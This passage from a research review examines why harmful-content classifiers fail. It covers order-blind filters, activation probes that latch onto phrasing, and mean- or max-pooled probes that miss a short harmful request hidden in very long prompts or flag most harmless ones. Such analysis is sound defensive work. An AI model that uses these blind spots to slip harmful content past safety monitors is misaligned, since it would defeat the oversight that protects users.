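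The classifiers relied on simpler cues. For at least 60% of the film reviews, a single word such as "thrilling" was enough to predict the label. For questions and answers, RoBERTa mostly matched similar words in the two texts. It has 144 attention heads, components that relate words to one another, and 15 of them did this matching. Switching off those 15 heads reduced accuracy on the selected examples from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads reduced it only to 97.0%.

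These models are old, but the score has limits for newer ones too, because it depends on both the classifier and the dataset. A strict bag-of-words classifier always scores 0, even on a task that is impossible without order, so the test needs a classifier that can use order. Such a classifier may still have learned to ignore it. Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to spot sentences with two swapped words before training it on each task. Its sensitivity on RTE rose from 0.38 to 0.72, and its accuracy on ordinary text rose from 72.2% to 73.2%. On film reviews, sensitivity rose from 0.31 to 0.46, but accuracy fell from 94.5% to 94.2%. The low scores were therefore partly due to training, though greater sensitivity to order did little for accuracy.

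A high score can also mislead. Shuffling makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, so when the models changed their answers on CoLA, the new answers were correct. Similarly, shuffled harmful instructions may be useless, so a filter that lets them through is not necessarily wrong. A classifier can also fail on shuffled text because its training data contained nothing like it. To distinguish this from a real need for order, a developer can train and test a second classifier on shuffled text. If it does as well as one trained and tested on normal text, this type of classifier gains nothing from order on that dataset.

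Finally, a classifier may stay accurate on shuffled text because it can reconstruct the original order. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Word Order's Impacts*, tested this possibility with GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model. They scrambled four types of text to various degrees and asked the model both to respond to the text and to restore its order. Accuracy barely changed on multiple-choice questions about computer science, but it fell by 35% on questions about which of two people was born first and by 26% on whether a piece of code would run forever. The model's scores for restoring the order showed a similar pattern. Between the mildest and the most severe scrambling, they fell by 13% for the computer science questions, 27% for the birth questions and 97% for the code.

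The remaining texts were opening phrases likely to lead to toxic continuations. Scrambling these phrases changed the score of the model's continuations by 13%, but the score measured flirtatiousness, which is a poor substitute for toxicity. The experiment is better evidence that the need for order varies between tasks than that toxicity doesn't need it.

### Testing on unseen data

Benchmarks usually take their training and test examples from the same sources. A classifier can then score well by recognising the sources, for instance when all the harmful prompts come from one collection with a characteristic style. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated in *False Sense of Security* whether this explains the high scores of activation probes for harmful prompts.

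Their probes used the activations for the last token of the prompt, usually from the language model's last layer. The classifier was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two classes. They trained it on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, and held back 20% of the data for testing. Accuracy was above 98% for every combination of model and data.

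They compared the probes with naive Bayes, which estimates how often each n-gram occurs in harmful and in harmless text and combines these frequencies to classify a text. Using single words and bigrams, it had an accuracy of 0.84 to 1.00 on the same data, with most results above 0.95. The probes were somewhat better, but n-gram counts alone were enough to achieve much of their performance.

The researchers then tested probes from seven language models on three collections that were absent from training:

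| Test collection | Content | Accuracy across models and training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back training sources | harmful and harmless | 98.8–100% |
| Dolly | harmless | 79.2–95.2% |
| HarmBench | harmful | 0.0–30.5% |
| AdvBench | harmful | 0.4–43.4% |

Accuracy can fall below 50% here because each unseen collection contains only one class. On HarmBench, an accuracy of 0% means the probe missed every harmful prompt. The probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, whether they were or not. Using a larger model did not reliably improve detection. With the same training data, a probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 caught 16.7% of AdvBench prompts, and one on the 8-billion-parameter version caught 41.7%.

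When the researchers asked three of the language models directly whether a prompt was malicious, the models were right on 96.5 to 100% of each collection. The models could therefore distinguish malicious prompts from the others, but the probes failed to use that ability. This test used the original collections, so it doesn't show how well direct questions work on harder cases with misleading wording.

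Sadhu and colleagues found a smaller loss with their own probe. Its mean AUROC over eleven sources was 0.849 when they calibrated it on the source they tested, and 0.728, the same as for TF-IDF, when they left that source out but still calibrated on others of the same type. When they calibrated it only on compliance data and tested it on safety data, the mean was 0.552, and in the opposite direction it was 0.476, both close to chance.

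A classifier that reads order can also learn the style of its sources, so a sharp drop in accuracy on unseen data does not by itself show that a task needs order. Comparing the two types of classifier on the same unseen data is more informative. If the one that reads order keeps more of its accuracy than a bag of words, it has probably learned something that transfers better than vocabulary. The probe and the bag of words tied at 0.728 on average, which gives no such evidence, although the probe did much better on the regulatory cases.

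### Replacing the harmful content

New data differs from old data in many ways, so it can't show which cue a classifier relied on. To change one thing at a time, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones of similar sound or form, while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

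These cleaned prompts should all be labeled harmless, but probes for three language models wrongly flagged 63 to 92% of them. The probes were responding to phrasing that the cleaned prompts shared with the harmful ones.

GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned prompts without changing their harmless meaning. Accuracy on the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts rose from 20.6–36.5% to 82.7–100%. The researchers concluded that the probes depended heavily on the phrasing of the instructions.

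The evidence for false alarms on familiar phrasing is strong, but the recovery after rephrasing has another possible explanation. These probes tended to label unfamiliar text as harmless, and rephrasing makes text less familiar, so they might have been right only because the wording was unfamiliar. The paper does not test rephrased harmful prompts, which would help to decide between the explanations. Some replacements were also odd. The instructions to GPT-4o suggested replacing "launder money" with "lauder clothes", and a prompt containing that phrase is not an ordinary harmless request.

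Vocabulary had a similar effect to phrasing. XSTest is a benchmark that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of these questions. On the harmless part of XSTest, Sadhu and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 41% for TF-IDF and 44% for their own probe. The guard models WildGuard and Qwen3Guard flagged only 1.2% and 5.6%, so a classifier can avoid most of these errors.

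*False Sense of Security* tests probes on prompts, which can differ from a model's outputs in style and content, and its probes use only the last token. Its figures therefore don't apply directly to output classifiers or to probes that pool activations over a whole text. But a developer can use the same procedure on outputs by replacing the dangerous substance or target in a harmful answer and checking whether the filter still flags it.

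### Crossing the factors

Some labels depend on the relation between two parts of a text. For example, whether a company has broken a rule depends on both the rule and what the company did. A simple test is to change the rule and see whether the verdict changes.

Sadhu and colleagues refitted their probe after altering the rules in OmniCompliance. The probe's mean AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rules and 0.955 when they deleted the rules, swapped them between cases or replaced them with rules from a different area of regulation. None of the 20 areas showed a significant drop. When they kept the rules and deleted the scenarios, the AUROC fell to 0.563, so nearly all of the signal came from the scenarios.

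Another test used 182 cases that Latent Policy Guard had flagged as violations. Deleting the violated rule changed the verdict in 44.5% of them, but replacing it with a rule that permits the same conduct changed the verdict in only 7.1%. The guard seems to respond more to the presence of a relevant rule than to what the rule permits.

Changing the rule is not enough if its wording reveals the answer. In an earlier test, the researchers paired each of 208 scenarios with one rule that permits the conduct and one that prohibits it. A classifier can pass this test by learning to tell permissive rules from prohibitive ones, without using the scenario. When the researchers trained a simple probe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on such pairs, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.943.

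Their benchmark of crossed rules and scenarios removes this shortcut, because each rule appears once with a violation and once without, and so does each scenario. One of their examples concerns a bank that wants to apply simplified checks to dormant accounts:

| | Retail account with $2,500 | Institutional account with $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of $1,000 for retail, $5,000 for institutional | violation | permitted |
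| Limit of $5,000 for retail, $1,000 for institutional | permitted | violation |

The benchmark has 200 such sets of four, from eight areas of regulation, and the labels follow mechanically from comparing the numbers.

This design is stricter than the example of 90-day deletion and one-year storage, where the two rules use different words. Here, the rules contain the same words and differ only in which limit belongs to which type of account. For either account, the two combined texts have the same bag of words and opposite labels, so an order-blind classifier can't score above 50%. A non-linear function solves the crossed pattern when the rules have different words, but it doesn't help here because the bag of words doesn't record which limit goes with which account.

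The table shows how the detectors did on the benchmark. The last column is the percentage of sets in which a detector got all four cases right. Random guessing would do this in 6.25% of sets.

| Detector | AUROC | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.500 | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0.0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Best probe trained on the crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
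| Language model giving an immediate verdict | 0.507 | 0.0% |
| Same language model, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Several detectors did worse than random guessing on complete sets. A detector that uses only the scenario gives the same verdict under both rules, so it always gets two of the four cases right and never all four. The simple probe scored 0.943 on the earlier pairs but only 0.616 when the researchers trained it on the crossed cases, which suggests that it had mostly learned from the pairs to recognise permissive and prohibitive rules.

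The last two rows show the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It improves greatly with written reasoning, but the researchers tested this on only 40 of the 200 sets, with one prompt. The 95% confidence interval for complete sets runs from 58.9% to 85.4%. Written reasoning also took more computation than an immediate verdict. The result shows that the benchmark is solvable, but not that step-by-step reasoning is the only way to solve it.

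### What a high lexical floor shows

If a bag-of-words classifier scores 0.98 on a benchmark, a similar score from another classifier doesn't show whether that classifier uses word order. It may interpret every sentence correctly, or it may only respond to the same words as the bag of words. A developer would need a different test to find out.

A high floor doesn't show that real harm can be detected without order. The benchmark may contain very few examples whose harm depends on arrangement, and a few minimal pairs barely lower the AUROC. The way the benchmark was built may also raise the floor. *PARALLAX* (2026) found a clear case of this in research on hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. On benchmarks with ready-made correct and false answers, a baseline that used only the text had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.98. When models wrote their answers freely, the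 same baseline scored about 0.50. Models also write freely in real use, so a floor from constructed examples can overstate how well a word-based filter would do.

A low floor does not prove that a task needs order. IFEval, which had the lowest floor in the audit at 0.574, uses a program to check whether a response follows instructions about its form. The probe of Sadhu and colleagues did not beat simple counts of formal features in any of the seven instruction categories. Such counts can also be order-blind, so a bag of words may fail because it has the wrong features. Unreliable labels or too little training data can also produce a low floor. Minimal pairs avoid these ambiguities by changing only the order of the words.

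## Text that changes meaning when its words are rearranged

A harmful text and a harmless one can contain the same words, or nearly the same. Two people may swap roles, a negation may apply to a different part of the sentence, or a writer may quote an insult in order to reject it. In instructions, the steps may be in a different order, or a warning may become a command. In a table, the meaning may depend on where the words appear on the page. Order-blind classifiers make different errors in each of these cases, and n-grams help more with some than with others.

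### Exchanged roles

"Anna threatened Ben" and "Ben threatened Anna" contain the same words. If Anna made the threat, a model that summarises the incident as "Ben threatened Anna" accuses the victim. An order-blind filter therefore either misses the false accusation or also flags the accurate summary.

Bigrams distinguish the two sentences, but their weights don't apply to other names. Bigrams can also mislead. If the filter ignores commas, "Anna, who worked with Ben, threatened him" contains "Ben threatened", although Anna made the threat.

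*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests how well models can tell whether two sentences mean the same thing when words have been swapped between them. It measures sensitivity to word order, not the detection of harm. In one pair, the first question is whether a bad person can become good, and the second is whether a good person can become bad. A program swapped words or phrases of the same kind, such as two place names, in questions from Quora and sentences from Wikipedia. It kept a new sentence only if a language model rated it not much less probable than the original. Annotators then corrected or rejected awkward sentences, and five people judged whether each pair had the same meaning.

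The researchers trained several models on ordinary pairs of Quora questions, then trained them again with about 12,000 of the new Quora pairs added. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | New pairs, before extra training | New pairs, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words and bigrams | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| Word matching without order (DecAtt) | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
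| Small network that compares runs of words (DIIN) | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

Only 31% of the new Quora pairs have the same meaning, so a model that always answers "same" would score about 31%. All four models scored close to that before the extra training. Even BERT had learned from the ordinary pairs to treat questions that share words as having the same meaning. Training on the extra pairs corrected this in BERT without lowering its accuracy on ordinary questions, but the bag-of-words model learned almost nothing from them. DIIN did nearly as well as BERT with 590,000 parameters instead of more than 100 million, so even a small model can learn from such pairs.

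Word matching's 67.4% is below the score of about 69% that a model would get by always answering "different". The Wikipedia pairs give clearer evidence. On those, the bag of words scored 55.8%, the same as always answering "different", and BERT scored 90.4%. Word matching scored 57.1%, which rose to 68.6% when it used word vectors from a network that reads the sentence in sequence.

However, the test put the bag-of-words model at a disadvantage. Two sentences counted as equivalent if the similarity of their vectors was above 0.5, and swapping two words changes only a few of a sentence's bigrams. A filter that scores one text at a time can give a single bigram a large weight, so bigrams may be more useful in a filter than in this test.

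### Negation

Suppose a forager has picked poisonous mushrooms and edible berries. "The berries are safe, the mushrooms are not" is good advice, but "The mushrooms are safe, the berries are not" could make someone ill. Both sentences contain the same bigrams. A filter needs runs of three words, such as "mushrooms are not", to distinguish them, and longer runs if more words separate the negation from what it applies to.

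Negation often adds words instead of rearranging them. Adding "do not" makes "Nurses deserve respect" hostile and "Nurses deserve abuse" harmless. No sum of separate word scores can classify both sentences and their negations correctly, because "not" would have to raise the score in one case and lower it in the other. An additive classifier needs trigrams such as "not deserve abuse", since the bigram "not deserve" occurs in both negated sentences. A non-linear classifier could classify them using single words, as long as the text contains only one such statement.

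Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, measured how hate speech filters handle negation. They wrote 3,728 short test cases and divided them into 29 tests, each for one type of hateful or harmless text. Ten trained annotators checked the labels. The researchers tested two BERT models, each trained on a different collection of tweets, and two commercial filters, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the negation and quotation tests.

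| Type of text | Correct label | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated praise ("X lives do not matter") | hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Negated hate ("No X deserves to die") | harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Condemnation that quotes hate | harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Condemnation that refers to hate | harmless | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |

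Perspective flagged nearly everything in both negation tests, so its 96.4% on negated praise is no evidence that it detected the negation. This is also why its average over the two tests is 50.1%, about the same as guessing. SiftNinja averaged 49.6% because it flagged almost nothing. The BERT models averaged 48.9% and 36.4%.

BERT can use word order, so an order-blind design does not explain its errors. The two BERT models share a design but differ by 24 points on negated praise, which suggests that the training data matters. Röttger and colleagues expected more training examples of negated hate and of condemnation to help.

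### Quoting and condemning

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes "cyclists are rude" uses the insult, while someone who writes "stop saying that cyclists are rude" only mentions it. People who write counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hateful or false statements, often have to mention the statements they are challenging.

Most counter-speech contains extra words, such as "stop saying", that even an order-blind classifier can use. But sometimes only the order differs:

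- He is wrong that cyclists are rude and right that they are slow
- He is right that cyclists are rude and wrong that they are slow

The first sentence rejects the insult and the second endorses it. Their bigrams differ ("is wrong" or "is right"), but the shortest sequence containing both "wrong" and "rude" is five words long.

*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) tests how far n-grams help in practice, using Hinglish, a mixture of English and Hindi written in Latin letters. The relevant part of the test has 72 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence applies a slur to a woman and the other condemns the slur, with a neutral marker in place of the slur. Each classifier had to label sentence patterns that were absent from its training data. A classifier using only single words with learned weights labelled 80% of the sentences correctly. Adding word pairs and short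 runs of characters raised this to 93% for the best classifier, but it labelled both sentences correctly in only 82% of the pairs.

N-grams therefore fix much of this failure, but not all of it. The kind of errors that remained depended on the rest of the data. In the test with only these pairs, the errors were mostly missed abuse. When the researchers added other types of sentence, a similar classifier also wrongly flagged 32% of the condemnations. The sentences come from 40 templates that the researchers wrote, so real text would probably be harder to classify. A large language model made no errors, but it had helped to write the test.

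Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used less artificial examples in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. They collected hateful statements and false claims about vaccines, each with a reply. They then asked GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It made the opposite mistake in about 4% of the original statements.

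When asked only whether a text was harmful, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation. Perspective wrongly flagged about 20% of the replies to hate and missed at least a third of the hate itself. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken a mention of harmful language for its use, but only 4.5% of the others. This fits the researchers' view that confusing mention with use causes false alarms, although some replies may be harder to classify correctly in both tasks.

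Better evidence comes from an experiment that taught GPT-4 the distinction using a definition, examples and an instruction to reason step by step. False alarms fell from 8.9% to 1.6% on replies to hate and from 10.2% to 4.2% on replies to misinformation. The share of harmful statements it caught fell by less than three percentage points in each case. The figures for hate are imprecise, with a margin of error of five percentage points on the original 8.9%.

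Newer models do much better on the same distinctions. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) reports HateCheck results from September 2026 for four general-purpose language models from Chinese developers. For each model, the average of its accuracy on hateful cases and its accuracy on harmless cases was between 95.3% and 96.6%, so none can have flagged more than about 9% of the harmless cases, whereas Perspective flagged 52% in 2020. MiniMax M3.1 Flash still wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 condemnations that quote hate (15.6%). Its explanations mentioned the quotation but still gave the derogatory words as the reason for flagging.

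HateCheck has been public for more than five years, so its test cases may have been in the models' training data. The results also don't transfer directly to guard models, which are often smaller and work from a fixed list of harms. Two guard models did well on XSTest's harmless questions that contain alarming words, but that benchmark doesn't test negation or quotation separately.

### Steps, warnings and layout

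"Cut the chicken, wash the board, slice the tomatoes" is safe kitchen advice. "Cut the chicken, slice the tomatoes, wash the board" contains the same words, but following it spreads bacteria from the chicken to the tomatoes.

Bigrams can distinguish these two texts because only the dangerous one contains "chicken slice". But in a full recipe, ten other steps might come between the chicken and the tomatoes. Safety then depends on whether one of those steps is washing the board, and no short run of words contains that information.

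Warnings cause a similar problem. "Cover the pan, do not cover the heater" is a sensible instruction, but "Cover the heater, do not cover the pan" uses the same words and could start a fire. The shortest sequence of words that links the prohibition to its object is four words long, "not cover the heater". Safety advice names dangerous acts to forbid them, so a filter that relies on single words is likely to flag it by mistake. A negative weight for "not" would reduce these false alarms, but it would lower the dangerous instruction's score by the same amount.

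In a table, the meaning depends on rows and columns:

| | Child | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Tablets per day | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a dosage table lists one tablet per day for a child and two for an adult. Swapping the two numbers would give the child an adult dose. Read row by row, the table becomes "child adult tablets per day 1 2", so an n-gram must be at least six words long to include both "child" and the child's dose. A larger table would require a longer n-gram. Word n-grams can't capture some layouts at all, such as a poem whose lines begin with the letters of a hidden word. A filter that removes line breaks before scoring loses this layout.

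PAWS consists of single sentences, and HateCheck's texts average about nine words, so neither shows how often filters fail on procedures, safety warnings or tables.

### Who bears the errors

Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, most of whom had experienced such hate. Several were concerned that filters penalise people for counter-speech that quotes a hateful post to criticise its author. An output classifier that raises the same false alarms could block a language model from drafting a reply to an abusive message, summarising a court case or explaining propaganda to a class.

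Wrong flags also affect some groups more than others. In Gligorić and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of the replies to hatred of Jews, but only 1.2% of the replies to hatred of women and 0.8% of those to hatred of migrants. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found similar differences in a 2024 audit of five commercial moderation services, which used more than five million queries. The services tended to flag counter-speech, reclaimed slurs, and harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jews. Half of the 400 were harmless, so the service wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200.

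Wang and Song compared hateful sentences that were identical except for the group they named. The model Hy4 Preview missed those about women 8.3 percentage points more often than those about other groups. It often treated hostility towards women as dislike of one individual. The word order was the same for every group, so a model that uses word order can still miss harm for other reasons.

### How common such text is

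Most harmful text may be recognisable by its vocabulary, in which case these failures would hardly matter. Results on general language tasks support part of this argument. When Pham and colleagues shuffled words, most correct answers stayed correct on five of six tasks. On four of those five, shuffling also hardly changed how much each word contributed to the decision.

Pairs of texts with the same words but different meanings are also rare in ordinary data. Among 400,000 pairs of Quora questions, Zhang and colleagues found about 1,000 with the same bag of words. Only a fifth of these, about 200 pairs or 0.05% of the total, differed in meaning.

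This figure understates how often order matters, because a sentence can depend on its order even if no one has written the rearranged version. If Anna threatened Ben, "Ben threatened Anna" is a false accusation even if the dataset doesn't contain the true sentence. A better indication is how often swapping words could change a sentence's meaning. Zhang and colleagues' program found a natural-sounding swap for only about 3% of sentences. Human judges found that 67% of the swaps in Quora questions and 88% of those in Wikipedia sentences changed the meaning. This suggests that at least about 2% of ordinary sentences have a plausible counterpart with the same words and a different meaning. The true share is probably higher, since the program swapped only words or phrases of the same kind. Mahowald and colleagues' upper estimate of 10 to 15% is not directly comparable, because it covers grammatical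 endings as well as word order.

The objection also overstates how much vocabulary reveals. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective missed 21% of the hate in a collection of mostly explicit comments, but 75% in a collection of mostly implicit hate, which avoids slurs and other obvious words. Part of the difference comes from the threshold. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts in the implicit collection, so a lower threshold could have caught more of the hate. But its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also fell from 0.97 to 0.83. These results are evidence against relying on telltale words, but they don't measure how much harm depends on word order, because implicit hate doesn't necessarily depend on it.

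None of these studies measured how much of the harmful text that language models produce depends on word order. The share probably varies between products, since a tool that helps moderators respond to abuse will quote far more abuse than a tool that writes software.

A filter can raise many false alarms even if only a small share of outputs quote abuse to condemn it. Suppose that 1% of a million outputs do. A filter with Perspective's error rate on such quotations in HateCheck, 84.4%, would raise 8,440 false alarms on these outputs alone. A filter with MiniMax M3.1 Flash's rate, 15.6%, would raise 1,560. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, both numbers exceed the 1,000 harmful outputs the filter is meant to catch.

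## Pooling a model's internal activations over long text

Averaging a language model's activations is only partly order-blind. Each activation depends on the words before it, so a mean-pooled probe can in principle distinguish "Anna threatened Ben" from "Ben threatened Anna".

Averaging a model's activations over a text discards their positions. Three high scores count the same whether they come from one sentence or from three different pages. A short harmful passage also has less effect on the average as the text around it gets longer.

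A language model that writes text processes it from left to right, so each word's activation can reflect only that word and the ones before it. In the sentence "Cyclists are rude, the leaflet says, and the leaflet is wrong", the activations for the first ten words would be the same if the last word were "right". Only the last word's activation can show whether the writer rejects the insult, and averaging over all eleven words gives it a weight of one eleventh.

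### Five ways to pool

Suppose a text has n tokens and the language model computes the activation a_t for token t. A linear probe multiplies each number in a_t by a learned weight and adds up the results. This gives a score for the token, z_t = θ · a_t, where θ is the list of weights and a high score indicates harm. Pooling combines the n token scores into one score for the whole text.

Mean pooling averages them:

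s = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_n) / n

Maximum pooling takes the highest:

s = max(z₁, z₂, …, z_n)

Last-token pooling uses only the final score and relies on the language model to have carried the relevant information forward:

s = z_n

Attention-weighted pooling is an average in which some tokens count more than others. A second list of learned weights, q, determines how much:

s = Σ w_t · z_t, with w_t = exp(q · a_t) / Σ exp(q · a_u)

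The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens u, so the weights w_t add up to 1. Probes often have several pairs of q and θ, called heads, and add up the heads' outputs.

Maximum-of-rolling-means pooling averages the scores in every window of k consecutive tokens and takes the highest average:

s = max over t of (z_t + z_{t+1} + … + z_{t+k−1}) / k

The table shows the results of these formulas for five token scores in two different orders. The windows are two tokens long, and for simplicity the attention weights are proportional to exp(z_t / 5).

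| Pooling | −2, 6, 6, −2, −2 | 6, −2, −2, −2, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 |
| Attention-weighted | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Last token | −2 | 6 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 6 | 2 |

The mean, the maximum and the attention-weighted average don't depend on the order of the activations. The attention-weighted average has the form that Zaheer and colleagues derived for functions of sets. It sums exp(q · a_t) · z_t and exp(q · a_t) over all tokens, then divides the first total by the second. Rolling means preserve some order because they depend on which scores are neighbours, but they ignore the order inside each window and the window's position in the text.

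### How the mean dilutes a short passage

Suppose a probe gives ordinary tokens a score of −2 and the tokens of a harmful passage a score of +10. If the passage is 50 tokens long, the mean over n tokens is

s = (50 × 10 − 2 × (n − 50)) / n = −2 + 600 / n

| Length of text in tokens | Mean score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 |
| 300 | 0.0 |
| 500 | −0.8 |
| 10,000 | −1.94 |
| 900,000 | −1.999 |

With a threshold of 0, the probe catches the passage only in texts of fewer than 300 tokens. A developer could lower the threshold for longer texts to just above −2, the score of a harmless text, but this becomes unreliable in very long texts because the passage's effect on the mean shrinks faster than the random variation. If the scores of individual tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of n scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n. At 500 tokens, the passage raises the mean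 by 1.2, about 27 standard deviations. At 900,000 tokens, it raises the mean by 0.0007, about 0.6 of a standard deviation. Real documents also differ in average score because of their subject and style, probably by far more than 0.0007.

Attention-weighted pooling reduces the dilution but doesn't prevent it. If q · a_t is 5 higher for harmful tokens than for ordinary ones, each harmful token gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of an ordinary token. In a text of 500 tokens, the passage has 94% of the total weight and the score is 9.3. In 900,000 tokens, it has 0.8% of the weight and the score is −1.9. With a threshold of 0, this probe misses the passage in texts longer than about 37,000 tokens, whereas a probe that uses the mean misses it in texts longer than 300.

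For the passage to keep half the total weight, the gap in q · a_t would have to be 2.2 at 500 tokens and 9.8 at 900,000. Training a probe only on short texts does little to produce such a large gap.

### How the maximum accumulates false alarms

The maximum avoids dilution. In the example, it is +10 at any length. But a single ordinary token with an unusually high score is enough to flag the whole text, and a longer text contains more tokens that could do so.

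Suppose an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold. If tokens are independent, the chance that at least one of n tokens exceeds it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

The chance of flagging a harmless text is 0.05% at 500 tokens and 59% at 900,000, so a filter that almost never flags a harmless email would flag most harmless prompts that contain a large codebase.

Tokens in real text are not independent, which can lower the share of harmless texts flagged. If high scores come in clusters of ten neighbouring tokens, for instance, there are only a tenth as many separate chances for a false alarm, and the share at 900,000 tokens falls to about 9%. But in some documents, such as a network security manual, every token may be more likely to score high.

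A stricter threshold also helps. To keep the false alarm rate at 0.05% over 900,000 independent tokens, the chance of a false alarm on each token would have to fall to about one in 1.8 billion. If the scores follow a bell curve, the threshold would have to rise from about 4.8 to 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and many harmful passages might still exceed it. If extreme scores are more common than on a bell curve, the threshold would have to rise further.

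Rolling means reduce false alarms by requiring several high scores in a row. With a ten-token window, the harmful passage fills a whole window and scores +10, but a single stray token with a score of +10 among scores of −2 raises its window only to −0.8. A window longer than the harmful passage dilutes its score, so ten harmful tokens that score +10 with a window of 10 score only +1 with a window of 40. False alarms still increase with text length because longer texts contain more windows, but they start from a much lower level.

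### Results on prompts of 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues measured both faults on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes used activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the 3,175 training examples were short, and none were long. They trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. They set the thresholds on short validation prompts. False alarms on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as missed attacks.

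The researchers built long prompts by combining short requests with the contents of several code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to the most that Gemini accepts. In the attack prompts, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The researchers excluded 1,711 long attacks whose requests also appeared in the training data, which left 436.

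The table shows the error rates of six probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received written instructions to classify the prompt.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long text | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
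| Attention probe with rolling means | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Sum of maxima, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

On short attacks, the probes differed by only about five percentage points. On long prompts, the probe based on the mean missed almost every attack, while the one based on the maximum caught every attack but also flagged four fifths of the harmless prompts. A developer who tested these probes only on short prompts would have had little warning of either failure.

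The attention probe failed by dilution, as the calculation with a gap of 5 would suggest. It missed 88% of the attacks and flagged none of the long harmless prompts, although the researchers say in describing their designs that attention causes too many false alarms on long text.

The researchers chose the attention probe with rolling means for further experiments. It computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest average. Each token's weight is relative only to the other tokens in its window, so text outside the window can't dilute it.

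The moving average in the table replaces the window with a running score:

E_t = α · z_t + (1 − α) · E_{t−1}

The probe takes the highest value of E_t. This experiment used α = 0.5, which gives the latest token half the total weight, so a single stray score of +10 among scores of −2 raises E_t to 4. The same score raises the mean of a ten-token window only to −0.8. The weaker smoothing is a plausible reason for the moving average's many false alarms, although this probe was also simpler in other ways.

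The sum of maxima adds up each head's highest token score. A version with fewer heads flagged only 7.76% of the long harmless prompts, possibly because every head's maximum rises with length and a probe with fewer heads sums fewer of these increases. But the results of these probes varied greatly between training runs, so the 82.14% is not a reliable estimate for the design in general.

Some of the errors depend on the threshold. In a second analysis, the researchers gave missed attacks a fifth of their previous weight, which raised the thresholds. The 20-head sum of maxima then flagged 23.40% of the long harmless prompts, down from 82.14%, and missed 0.87% of the long attacks. The selected probe flagged 0.37% of the harmless prompts and missed 9.96% of the attacks. The mean missed every long attack. A much lower threshold might catch more of them, but the researchers don't report how well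 the mean ranks long attacks above long harmless prompts.

Training the attention probe on long text also solved the problem, reducing its misses from 87.88% to 1.34%, perhaps because the probe learned to give harmful tokens a larger share of the weight. This training cost 22 times as much, since activations for texts of up to a million tokens don't all fit in the processors' memory at once. A developer who needs a single probe may accept the cost, but it is a greater obstacle for an automated search like the one in the same study, in which a language model wrote and revised about 2,500 probe designs. The best design from that search also pooled by extremes, combining the highest and lowest values of each feature. It missed 4.76% of the long attacks and flagged 1.72% of the long harmless prompts. The search used some long prompts to choose between designs, so its result is weaker evidence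 of how well probes trained on short text work on long text.

The study tested only prompts. Few responses are close to 900,000 tokens long, so a filter that scores responses alone would have less dilution and fewer chances for a false alarm. A classifier that scores the response together with the conversation can have much longer texts to process.

### Results on shorter texts

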